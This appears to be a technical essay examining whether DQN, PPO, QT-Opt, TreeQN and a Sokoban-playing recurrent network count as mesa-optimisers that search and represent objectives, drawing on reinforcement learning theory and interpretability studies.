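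The action probabilities depend heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, they would be about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19, while at 0.01 the top action would get more than 0.9999. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* that the result converges to the ordinary maximum as the temperature approaches zero.

In a game with many steps, the Q-values must also include the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later. A Q-function that includes them is called a *soft Q-function*. Its training target is like DQN's, except that τ log Z for the next state replaces the highest next Q-value. If the next state had the three Q-values above, DQN would use 1.0 and soft Q-learning would use about 1.03.

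Nachum and colleagues prove that, at every state, the best entropy-regularised policy is the softmax of the best soft Q-values. They also show that a single network can output Q-values from which one formula gives the policy and another gives the value of the state, so there is no need for a separate critic.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel extend the connection from the finished policy to training. They show that when the data come from the current softmax policy, the expected update in soft Q-learning equals a policy gradient update plus an update that corrects a critic. Richemond (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence*, gives a shorter argument for the equivalence. The argument is rigorous for problems with a single decision but heuristic in general.

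Schulman, Chen and Abbeel also tested their result on Atari games using A2C, an older policy gradient method that resembles PPO. At a temperature of 0.01, the theory gives the critic's error a weight of 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. The larger weight made learning unstable for both methods, so the researchers rescaled part of the update. The soft Q-learning version then learned in much the same way as A2C.

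Under the right conditions, a network trained to output Q-values and one trained to output probabilities can be the same network with the same weights. Taking the argmax of its outputs gives an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, and applying a softmax and sampling gives a stochastic policy. This equivalence is awkward for the view that the Q-value network belongs to an agent that searches and the probability network does not.

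The probabilities preserve the differences between the Q-values, but not the Q-values themselves. From 0.731 and 0.269, one can work out that the first action is worth 0.1 more than the second, since 0.1 × log(0.731/0.269) is about 0.1. But Q-values of 6.0, 5.9 and 5.2 would give exactly the same probabilities, so one cannot work out how much either action is worth.

### Why ordinary PPO policies don't meet the conditions

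PPO in practice departs from the theory in several ways, beginning with the entropy bonus. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the bonus as an optional aid to exploration. Schulman and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari and no bonus in their main comparison on robotics tasks. Without a bonus, the best policy in the worked example would give the three actions probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. A reader could not tell from these probabilities that the second action was nearly as good as the first and the third was much worse.

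Even when PPO has an entropy bonus, it is usually not the kind the equivalence requires. It rewards randomness in the states the agent visited but ignores how an action affects the randomness of later decisions. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel point out that this common shortcut doesn't correctly estimate the gradient of the return with entropy included. On Atari, the version of A2C that included later entropy did as well as the usual one or possibly better, so the shortcut may not matter much for scores, but it does matter for reading soft Q-values off the action probabilities.

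The coefficient isn't a fixed temperature either. In the PPO set-up that *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes, the algorithm normalises the advantages in each small batch, typically by dividing them by their standard deviation. With a coefficient of 0.01, the effective temperature in units of reward is 0.05 for a batch whose advantages have a standard deviation of 5, and 0.0005 for one whose advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05. A single softmax formula can't recover returns from the policy's probabilities if the temperature kept changing while the policy was learning those probabilities.

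The theory also describes the best possible policy, and training normally stops before reaching it. Schulman and colleagues trained for one million steps on the robotics tasks and 40 million frames on Atari, whether or not the policies had finished improving. Clipping makes the probabilities of a partly trained policy harder to interpret. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one reaches a fixed limit, a sample favouring that action stops pushing the probability up, whether its advantage is 2 or 20. The final probability may therefore depend as much on how many batches favoured the action as on how much better it was.

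PPO also gets very little evidence about the returns of actions it rarely takes. At a probability of 0.0002, the third action in the example would come up about once in 5,000 visits to that state. PPO can therefore learn that an action is bad enough to avoid without learning how bad it is.

For these reasons, the probabilities of an ordinary PPO policy are not a reliable substitute for Q-values. This doesn't show that DQN searches and PPO doesn't. An Atari PPO agent set to take its most probable action also performs an argmax, so it could differ from DQN only in what the numbers mean. The case that the two differ in search is stronger when the PPO agent samples its actions, because it then sometimes takes an action with a low score. The case is strongest for a robot controlled by a Gaussian policy, because that agent has no list of scored actions.

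### QT-Opt: a search outside the network

Q-functions can also control robots, but this requires a way to take an argmax over infinitely many actions. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used one for robot arms that learned to pick up objects. An action specified how to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. The network took a camera image and one possible action as input, and estimated that action's value.

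To choose an action, the program samples 64 candidates and has the network score each one. It then fits a Gaussian to the best six and draws another 64 candidates from it, so the network scores 128 candidates over two rounds for each of the robot's movements. This method, the *cross-entropy method*, suits the problem because good actions may lie far apart. For example, reaching for either of two objects might have a high value, while reaching into the gap between them has a low one.

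This seems clearly to be a search, because the scores from the first round determine where the program looks in the second, and further rounds could find a better action. Unlike DQN, the program doesn't get all its scores from a single pass, so that objection doesn't apply here. The search is also useful in practice. After training on more than 580,000 grasp attempts, the system picked up objects 96% of the time, even though it had not seen them before.

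But the program searches only for the next movement, not for a sequence of movements, and later events affect the choice only through the Q-value. Programmers also wrote the entire search, as they did DQN's argmax. QT-Opt's network learns only to score movements, so the system as a whole can meet the search part of the definition without the network being a mesa-optimiser.

Kalashnikov and colleagues contrast their method with systems that train a second network to output a high-value action directly, which they say "amortizes the maximization". *Amortised optimisation* means using a mapping learned in advance instead of comparing options afresh for each input. The second network learns by adjusting its actions in the direction that raises the Q-value, and once trained it needs only one pass to act. Two robots could therefore share a Q-function and make nearly the same movements, even though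 one compares 128 candidates each time and the other compares none. Kalashnikov and colleagues chose the search because training the second network is often unstable, a practical reason unrelated to which robot has goals.

### TreeQN: a search built into the network

A network can also contain the comparison itself. In *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017), Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues replaced the last layers of a DQN with a small tree search. The earlier layers turn the screen into a list of numbers that serves as the internal state. For each action, the network then predicts the reward and the next internal state. It repeats this from each predicted state, so three actions and a depth of two give 3 states and then 9 more.

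The network estimates a value for the predicted states and works backwards to the current state. At each branching point it combines the values of the next actions, giving more weight to the higher ones. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 3, the combined value is about 2.76, whereas a maximum would give 3. The network then discounts the combined value and adds the predicted reward to get a new estimate for the action that led there. It also mixes in its direct estimates for the intermediate states. The result is one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, as usual.

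In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the TreeQN agent "an optimizer by design". Its search happens inside the network, but programmers designed the tree, and training supplies the predictions and values. Whether an ordinary DQN could learn something similar in its hidden layers depends on what training can produce.

TreeQN did better than a comparable DQN on eight of nine Atari games. On Seaquest, its best average score was about 9,300 with a tree of depth one, compared with about 3,500 for the DQN and 3,900 for a wider DQN. But looking further ahead didn't consistently help. In a simple box-pushing game, trees of depth two and three learned faster and reached higher scores than a tree of depth one, while on Atari the differences between depths one and two were mixed. Much of the benefit on Atari may therefore have come from splitting each Q-value into a reward and the value of the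 next state, which a tree of depth one already does.

Farquhar and colleagues also built ATreeC, which has the same tree followed by a softmax. They trained it as a policy with A2C and reported that it matched or beat ordinary A2C on all nine games. A network trained by policy gradients can therefore contain as much search as a Q-network, and the same design could also be trained with PPO. Classifying agents by their training method would put TreeQN and ATreeC in different categories even though the same tree produces their outputs.

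The tree may not really be planning. Farquhar and colleagues found that training the predicted rewards to match real ones helped, but doing the same for the predicted states didn't, so they left it out. The internal state for "left, then left" therefore doesn't have to resemble what the game would look like after two moves to the left. They acknowledge that one can also view TreeQN as an ordinary network with an unusual arrangement of layers. In the trained agents they inspected, the trees sometimes ranked sensible sequences of actions above poor ones, but the agents often didn't go on to follow the highest-scoring branches. An agent may change its plan when it sees a new screen, so this doesn't prove that the tree does no planning. Still, the network's design as a tree search is weak evidence that the trained weights perform one.

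## Whether Q-values or action probabilities represent an objective

Mikulik claimed that a well-trained Q-function "is literally representing the agent's objective", and that PPO training need not produce anything similar. If he is right, a well-trained DQN agent meets the search criterion's requirement for an explicitly represented objective, but a PPO agent might not, even when both choose actions by argmax.

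"Objective" could mean either the reward or the Q-value. In Breakout, the Q-value for moving left depends on the points for a brick, but also on how the ball will bounce and how the agent will play afterwards. It can fall because bricks are now worth fewer points, which changes what counts as success, or because the ball has sped up, which only makes success harder to achieve.

### A task with two states

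A very small task makes the difference easier to see. The agent starts in state A, and gamma is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0 | the agent moves to B | 0.9 |
| A | right | 0.5 | the task ends | 0.5 |
| B | finish | 1 | the task ends | 1 |

Finishing in B has a Q-value of 1, equal to its reward. Going left earns nothing immediately but leads to B, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going right has a Q-value of 0.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes left.

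The number 0.9 doesn't show when the reward arrives. An action that paid 0.9 immediately and ended the task would have the same Q-value.

### Working back from values to rewards

With all the Q-values and the rules of the task, one can still work out the rewards. If the Q-values are exact, each one equals the target that DQN would compute for it, a relation called the *Bellman equation*. Rearranging it gives

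r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − gamma × max Q(s′, a′)

The reward for left is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The other two actions end the task, so their rewards equal their Q-values, 0.5 and 1.

A softmax policy contains less information than the Q-values, because it preserves only the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent goes left in A with probability 0.982 and right with probability 0.018, so anyone who knows the temperature can recover the gap of 0.4. In B, the agent has only one action, which it takes with probability 1 whatever the reward. A task that gave a reward of 0.9 for going left and no reward in B would therefore produce the same policy.

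We can infer even less from an agent that always takes the best action. If the rewards for left and right stay at 0 and 0.5, the choice of left shows only that 0.9 times B's reward is more than 0.5, so B's reward could be any number above about 0.56.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved general versions of these results for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They asked which changes to the rewards would leave a Q-function or a policy unchanged, since no amount of data about the Q-function or policy could reveal those changes.

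The only changes to the reward that leave a Q-function unchanged are those that keep every action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 for reaching one state and 0 for reaching the other has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for reaching either, so the Q-values are the same. This holds for optimal Q-functions, soft Q-functions and the Q-function of any given policy. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in the two-state task, the Q-function determines the reward completely.

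Reward changes called *potential shaping* are also undetectable from a softmax policy with a known temperature. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state, with zero for the end of the task, and adds gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 1 in B and 0 in A, the reward for going left rises by 0.9 and the reward for finishing falls by 1, which gives the alternative task above. After discounting, the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it, so no action becomes better or worse relative to the others.

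An optimal policy narrows down the reward function the least. Even if it gives some probability to every optimal action, it is compatible with every reward function that makes the same actions optimal.

These theorems support part of Mikulik's contrast. An exact Q-function contains more information about the reward than even an ideal softmax policy does. An ordinary PPO policy contains even less, because its probabilities are not a reliable guide to Q-values.

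But calculating the reward this way requires knowing where each action leads, and DQN learns without building an explicit model of that, so whoever does the calculation has to supply the rules of the game. Barnett's reading of the definition requires the objective to be easy to extract, which it hardly is if extracting it takes a complete model of Breakout.

The recovered reward may not carry over to different rules either. In the example with two equally likely states, suppose the probabilities change to 90% and 10%. A reward of 2 in the likelier state and 0 in the other now averages 1.8, while a reward of 1 in both still averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, the old Q-values place no limit on the expected reward of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

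### What makes a score an objective

The backward calculation always gives an answer, even for a network that has learned nothing. Suppose an untrained network outputs 0.3 for left, −0.2 for right and 0.7 for finishing. The formula gives rewards of −0.33, −0.2 and 0.7, and the network's outputs are the correct Q-values for a task with those rewards. Random weights don't represent an objective in any interesting sense, so being able to calculate rewards from a network's outputs isn't enough to show that it represents one. A trained Q-function is more interesting because the calculated rewards should match the game's actual rewards, but only if the Q-values are accurate.

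One could also ignore rewards and treat the actions available now as the alternatives in a search. The Q-function then scores those alternatives, as the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires, and Mikulik's claim is true almost by definition. But a PPO agent's probabilities also score its actions, so on this reading they represent its objective just as much as Q-values represent a DQN agent's.

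A better reason to treat them differently is that Q-values are predictions about the game, so they can be wrong. For example, playing the game can show that a Q-value of 0.9 for left was too high or too low. An action probability of 0.982 might make for a bad policy, but it doesn't predict anything about the game.

A Q-value represents expected return, though, and a prediction of return isn't an aim. If the argmax were replaced with an argmin, the same network would give an agent that always takes the action with the lowest predicted return, so it would go right in A. The network's predictions would be as accurate as before. Mikulik's phrase "the agent's objective" therefore fits the network and its action rule together better than the network alone.

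*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about policy gradient methods such as PPO, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. This definition doesn't mention representation, and an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Showing that a PPO agent's action probabilities don't represent reward is therefore not enough to show that the agent isn't a reward optimizer in this sense.

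### Editing the stored numbers

Another way to find out what a stored number does is to change it and see how the agent behaves. For example, a planner and a *tabular* Q-agent might both go left in A. The planner stores the rewards and rules of the task and calculates the value of each action whenever it has to choose. The Q-agent is tabular, meaning it stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state.

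Suppose someone lowers the planner's stored reward for finishing in B from 1 to 0.2. The next time the planner is in A, it calculates a value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for going left, compares it with 0.5 and goes right. Now suppose someone makes the same change to the Q-agent's stored value for finishing in B. In A, the Q-agent still compares 0.9 with 0.5 and goes left, and in B it takes the only action there is. Its behaviour doesn't change, because it never uses B's value to calculate A's.

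The Q-agent's stored values affect its behaviour, but each one matters only in its own state. Lowering the value of going left below 0.5 would make the agent go right. In a larger task, someone might have to edit the value of every action that leads towards B, even from twenty moves away, to stop the agent heading there, while the planner would still need only one edit.

During training, the Q-agent does use B's value to calculate A's. Suppose the game itself starts giving a reward of 0.2 in B, and the agent resumes learning with updates that move each value halfway to its target. In the first game, B's value falls to 0.6, but the value of left stays at 0.9 because the agent updated it before reaching B. Over the next three games, the value of left falls to 0.72, 0.54 and 0.405. The agent therefore goes left four more times before switching to right, whereas with frozen values it would have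 kept going left.

By this test, the planner has a stored objective, while the frozen Q-agent has only the results of earlier calculations. The looser reading of the 2019 definition does not require that a single edit redirect the agent everywhere. On that reading, though, the Q-agent's objective would consist of separate scores for separate states, and nothing in the frozen agent would keep them consistent with each other. Mikulik had hoped that an internal evaluation would help people predict how an agent fails, and for that purpose it matters whether one evaluation guides all the agent's choices or thousands each guide one.

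### Shared weights in a real DQN

A real DQN uses the same weights to calculate the values for every screen, rather than storing them as separate entries that can be edited. Changing the weights to lower B's value will therefore usually change A's values as well. The effect on the agent's choice depends on how the network calculates its outputs.

Suppose a small network has a weight w, currently 1, and outputs w for finishing in B, 0.9 × w for going left and a fixed 0.5 for going right. Reducing w to 0.2 lowers the value of left to 0.18, so the agent goes right, just as the planner did. In this network, w works like a stored estimate of the prize in B. If the output for right were 0.5 × w instead, the same edit would lower it to 0.1, and the agent would still go left because w only sets the overall scale. Both versions output the same Q-values before the edit, so nobody could tell from those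 outputs which one would respond like a planner.

Experiments on Atari agents show how far the effects of a weight change can spread. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single training update changes which action has the highest Q-value. In Double DQN, a variant of DQN, that action changed in about 9% of states, even though each update used only 32 stored steps of play. In R2D2, a larger agent with a form of memory, it changed in about 6%. Before seeing the results, more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, had guessed how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured figure of about one.

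Schaul and colleagues think this *policy churn* comes from noisy network updates, each of which can affect the outputs for every state and action. When they switched from deep learning to a linear function partway through training, churn fell sharply. Training on the actual returns instead of the network's own estimates made little difference, so DQN's moving targets are probably not the main cause. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) also describes unexpected changes in the network's outputs for states outside the training batch, and argues that changes in the values and the policy reinforce each other.

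Churn shows that a real DQN doesn't behave like a table, but not that the network passes the intervention test. In a planner, lowering the reward in B affects only the actions that lead to B. The churn figures count how often the preferred action changes, but they don't show whether the changes follow the rules of the game as they would in a planner.

### How accurate learned Q-values are

Mikulik's claim applies only if the learning has gone well, and DQN has a built-in tendency to overestimate returns. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two estimates will be 1.1 three times out of four and 0.9 otherwise, so it averages 1.05 even though each estimate is right on average. DQN's targets use the maximum, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

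*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that errors in Q-value estimates don't have to be random to cause overestimation. If all the actions in a state are equally good, and the errors average to zero across the actions without all being zero, the highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where m is the number of actions and C is the average squared error. With four actions and a C of 0.03, the overestimate is at least 0.1.

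This is only a minimum, and the typical overestimate grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate with m actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or about 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for eighteen. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimation in a simple task with random rewards, and finds that the overestimation grows with both the number of actions and the variance of the rewards.

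Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared DQN's predictions with the returns its trained agents obtained. They found that DQN overestimated returns in all 49 Atari games they tested, by varying amounts. The overestimation was extreme in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where the agents' scores dropped when it began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. An action that the current network overrates is less likely to get an inflated value in the training target. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, but the average score in Breakout fell from about 401 points to 375.

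Overestimating Q-values doesn't necessarily make an agent play worse. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns, and adding the same amount to every Q-value would leave every choice unchanged. But it would change the rewards recovered from the Q-values. With gamma at 0.99, adding 10 to every Q-value makes the recovered reward 0.1 too high for each ordinary step and 10 too high for an action that ends the game. DQN's training rewards on Atari are never more than 1, so the rewards recovered from a perfect player's Q-values could be very different from the ones it trained on.

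Smaller errors can matter too, because recovering a reward usually means subtracting one large number from another. Suppose an action has a true Q-value of 10 and no immediate reward, so the best value in the next state is about 10.1. If the network overestimates the 10 by 2% and underestimates the 10.1 by 2%, the calculation gives a reward of about 0.4 instead of 0.

Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) points out that the target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two tend to have the same errors. Its method trains two Q-functions on different samples of play, and each evaluates the actions that the other rates highest. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and did better on 47 of 57 Atari games.

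A high score also doesn't mean that the preferences have settled. Schaul and colleagues found that late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. They estimate that a DQN-like agent changes its preferred action about a million times in each state over a full run of ten million updates. Some of this is harmless, because in many states several actions lead to equally good results. But they found that most switches were not between actions that do the same thing, and that switches were less common when the gaps between Q-values were larger. The exact ranking of actions in a frozen DQN may therefore depend partly on which update came last.

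In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note that separate training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can also produce agents that earn similar returns but behave differently. They prove that the difference between two softmax policies with the same temperature is limited by the difference between their Q-values, relative to that temperature. Suppose one run gives left and right values of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.7. If the agents take the argmax, the first goes left and the second goes right. With a softmax at a temperature of 1, they go left with probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.48.

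Hussing and colleagues used this result to make training runs more consistent. Their method trains two Q-functions side by side and raises the temperature in states where the two disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the differences between the policies from separate runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in their returns. Every run of a task used the same reward, so the simpler explanation for the differences in behaviour is that the agents made different errors in predicting the same return. If each agent's Q-function were its objective, agents trained on the same reward would often end up with different objectives.

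## Whether a trained network can learn to search internally

A network that outputs only Q-values or action probabilities could still compare plans in its hidden layers. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned this possibility for DQN in 2019, when no network was known to have learned to do it. The most detailed evidence since then comes from small networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game. Researchers have studied how these networks work internally, and they seem to plan dozens of moves ahead.

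### What learned search would look like

Suppose a network has to choose between pushing a box left and pushing it down. If it searches for the better move, its *activations* (the numbers its layers compute from a particular input) should represent both options, at least briefly. Some of these should be scores based on where each option leads, and changing a score should be able to change the choice. More computation should also tend to improve the choice, because the network can follow each option further or consider more options.

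None of these signs is enough alone to show that a network searches. If an agent has learned to push left whenever there is a wall on the right, its next move will be predictable from its activations even though it hasn't compared any options. Many calculations also improve with time without comparing options, as long division does when each step gives another correct digit. The scores for the options and their effect on the choice are the most informative signs, since a set of learned responses wouldn't need them, but they are the hardest to find.

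### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor. A program generates them at random, and there are far too many for an agent to memorise. The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

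Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network that all the later studies examine, the deep repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. It chooses a move as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid with a list of numbers for each square.
2. Three layers with memory process the grid in turn. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square. The first number of every square forms one *channel*, the second number forms another, and so on, so each channel is like a map of the board. A layer updates a square mainly from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, along with a rough summary of the whole board.
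3. The network runs the three layers three times, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a *tick*.
4. A final part turns the grid into a probability for each of the four moves, plus a value estimate for the critic. The agent samples a move, and the layers keep their memory for the next one.

Unlike TreeQN, the DRC has no search tree in its design. If it searches, training produced the search.

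### Planning inferred from behaviour

Guez and colleagues looked for three kinds of behaviour that they expected from a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They chose not to define planning by what happens inside the network, because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. The search criterion might well exclude such a network, for the same reason that it excludes the table of minimax moves.

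The DRC did well on new levels. The table gives the percentage of test levels that several networks solved after 20 million and one billion training steps.

| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| Memory layers without the grid | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC (built-in tree) | 1 | 57 |

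When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. After training on levels with four boxes, the larger network performed only 3.5% worse on levels with seven.

These results show that the DRC learned something general, but that could be a set of good rules of thumb rather than search. The ordinary convolutional network solved 92% of the levels, so a high score isn't reliable evidence of search.

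The test of extra time is more specific. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could keep computing while the board stayed the same. The DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler network with memory but no grid didn't improve. A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, a post by the research organisation FAR AI about a copy of the DRC, asked whether the network was using the extra time to search, since it might instead be extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. The agent's scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

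### Reading the plan from the activations

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR AI (2024) examined the internals of their copy of the network. They distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

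To look for a plan, they trained *probes*, formulas fitted to predict some fact from a weighted sum of the activations. Their most successful probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 86% on difficult levels. It predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to make the probe predict a different direction. The box then went in the new direction about 49% of the time. Many of the failures occurred when the new direction would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. The same edits with a probe for the agent's own path worked much less often (about 7% and 21% on the same two measures),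 which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

The plan in the activations also grew longer and more accurate while the agent stood still for six steps, and this extra time raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agents had even learned to give themselves extra time to plan. They sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early ones. The plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during circles and 1.4 at comparable moments outside them. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving.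 The smaller this penalty was, the more often agents stood still instead of circling. Some circles may be accidents, but this pattern is hard to explain unless training had favoured the delay.

None of this shows that the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues saw it revise a plan, but found no sign that it held two plans at once or gave each plan its own value. They also ran A\*, a standard search algorithm, on the same levels. The number of positions A\* examined was only weakly related to how much thinking time the network needed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating and evaluating several plans. *Pacing outside the box* had called the same network a mesa-optimiser, a term that requires search under the 2019 definition.

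### Changing the plan to change the route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate DRC and reached a more positive conclusion. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. An agent could meet this definition by making one plan, finding a fault in it and making another, without holding several plans at the same time.

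For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions for all the squares form a map of what the agent will do. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board.

Bush and colleagues watched these maps change from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and often met in the middle. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal. In some levels, the maps first showed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one that replaced it. The researchers took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and they call this part of their analysis qualitative.

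They had stronger evidence that the plans affect behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then edited the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Edits of the same size in random directions worked in about 30% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels, with a lot of variation.

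Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This timing supports the idea that the network uses the extra time to plan, although the benefit and the probes' accuracy might both simply increase as the network gets better at the game.

These experiments show that the plan causes the actions, but not what causes the network to select one plan over another, which matters most for the search criterion.

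### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning mechanism of the network from the 2024 paper by studying its weights. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because 59 of the network's 96 channels are *path channels*, which store future moves directly. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

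To check this, the researchers erased the information that one group of channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the path channels cut the number of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 10% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the number by 41%.

To build its plan, the network's encoder first marks squares next to boxes and targets. The weights between path channels then extend each mark by about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps. Another route can then grow from an earlier square.

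Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage by making the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test, the change stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of a route in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 49% for channels that store moves coming up soon. One edit at a wall could therefore change the plan at other squares, much as editing a reward changed the plan in the two-state task.

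They also found the competition between plans that was missing in 2024. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at about the same strength. On the box's square, each direction's channel lowers the activations in the others, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the weaker one. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes remained active.

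However, the strength of a route isn't an estimate of return. Longer routes earn the agent less reward, but the path channels do not directly record length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner. To separate length from connection time, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

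Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that its learned value function differs harmlessly from the training reward. The difference exists, but they had to write the routes into the network's memory by hand to show it.

Their account of the mechanism also helped them fix a failure. The network couldn't solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, however much time it had, because the numbers in the path channels faded as a route got longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 by 25. They found similar path channels and extension weights in four more networks they trained separately, and most of these also had the competition between directions.

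### Whether the disagreement is about facts

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found neither two plans active at once nor a mechanism for choosing between them, but in 2025 they found both in the same network. The later finding is more convincing because they could stop the competition between plans by removing particular weights. It is also consistent with Bush and colleagues' observation that routes grow in parallel.

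The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since people could agree about every weight in the network and still describe it differently. By the 2024 definition, a search has to evaluate the predicted outcomes of plans and select the plan with the highest value. One could say that the DRC does this crudely, because a route gains strength when it reaches a target and loses strength when it hits a wall. One could also say that the routes only compete with each other and that the network never evaluates where any of them leads.

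Breadth-first search weakens the second description as an objection. It explores outwards from the start, one step at a time, and returns the first route that reaches the goal. It scores routes only by whether they have reached the goal, and finds the shortest one only because it explores in order of length, yet everyone calls it a search. The DRC's procedure is messier, but it also extends several partial routes, drops blocked ones and favours those that connect early, so it seems reasonable to say it meets the search part of the 2019 definition.

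It is harder to say whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Some channels mark the targets, and routes grow from those marks, so the goal of "boxes on targets" can be located in the network. But the choice of route also depends partly on weights that favour early connection, and these don't look much like a stored objective.

The mechanism explains how the network picks a route for a box, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides which box to push next, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Many levels are hard because the boxes must be pushed in the right order, and the network may choose that order with rules of thumb instead of comparing complete solutions.

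### What carries over to DQN and PPO

None of these networks was a DQN or PPO agent. Guez and colleagues and the FAR AI team trained theirs with IMPALA, and Bush and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Guez and colleagues. Like PPO, IMPALA is an actor-critic method, so it trains a policy together with a critic. The main difference is that when data comes from a slightly outdated policy, IMPALA reweights the data, whereas PPO clips the probability ratio.

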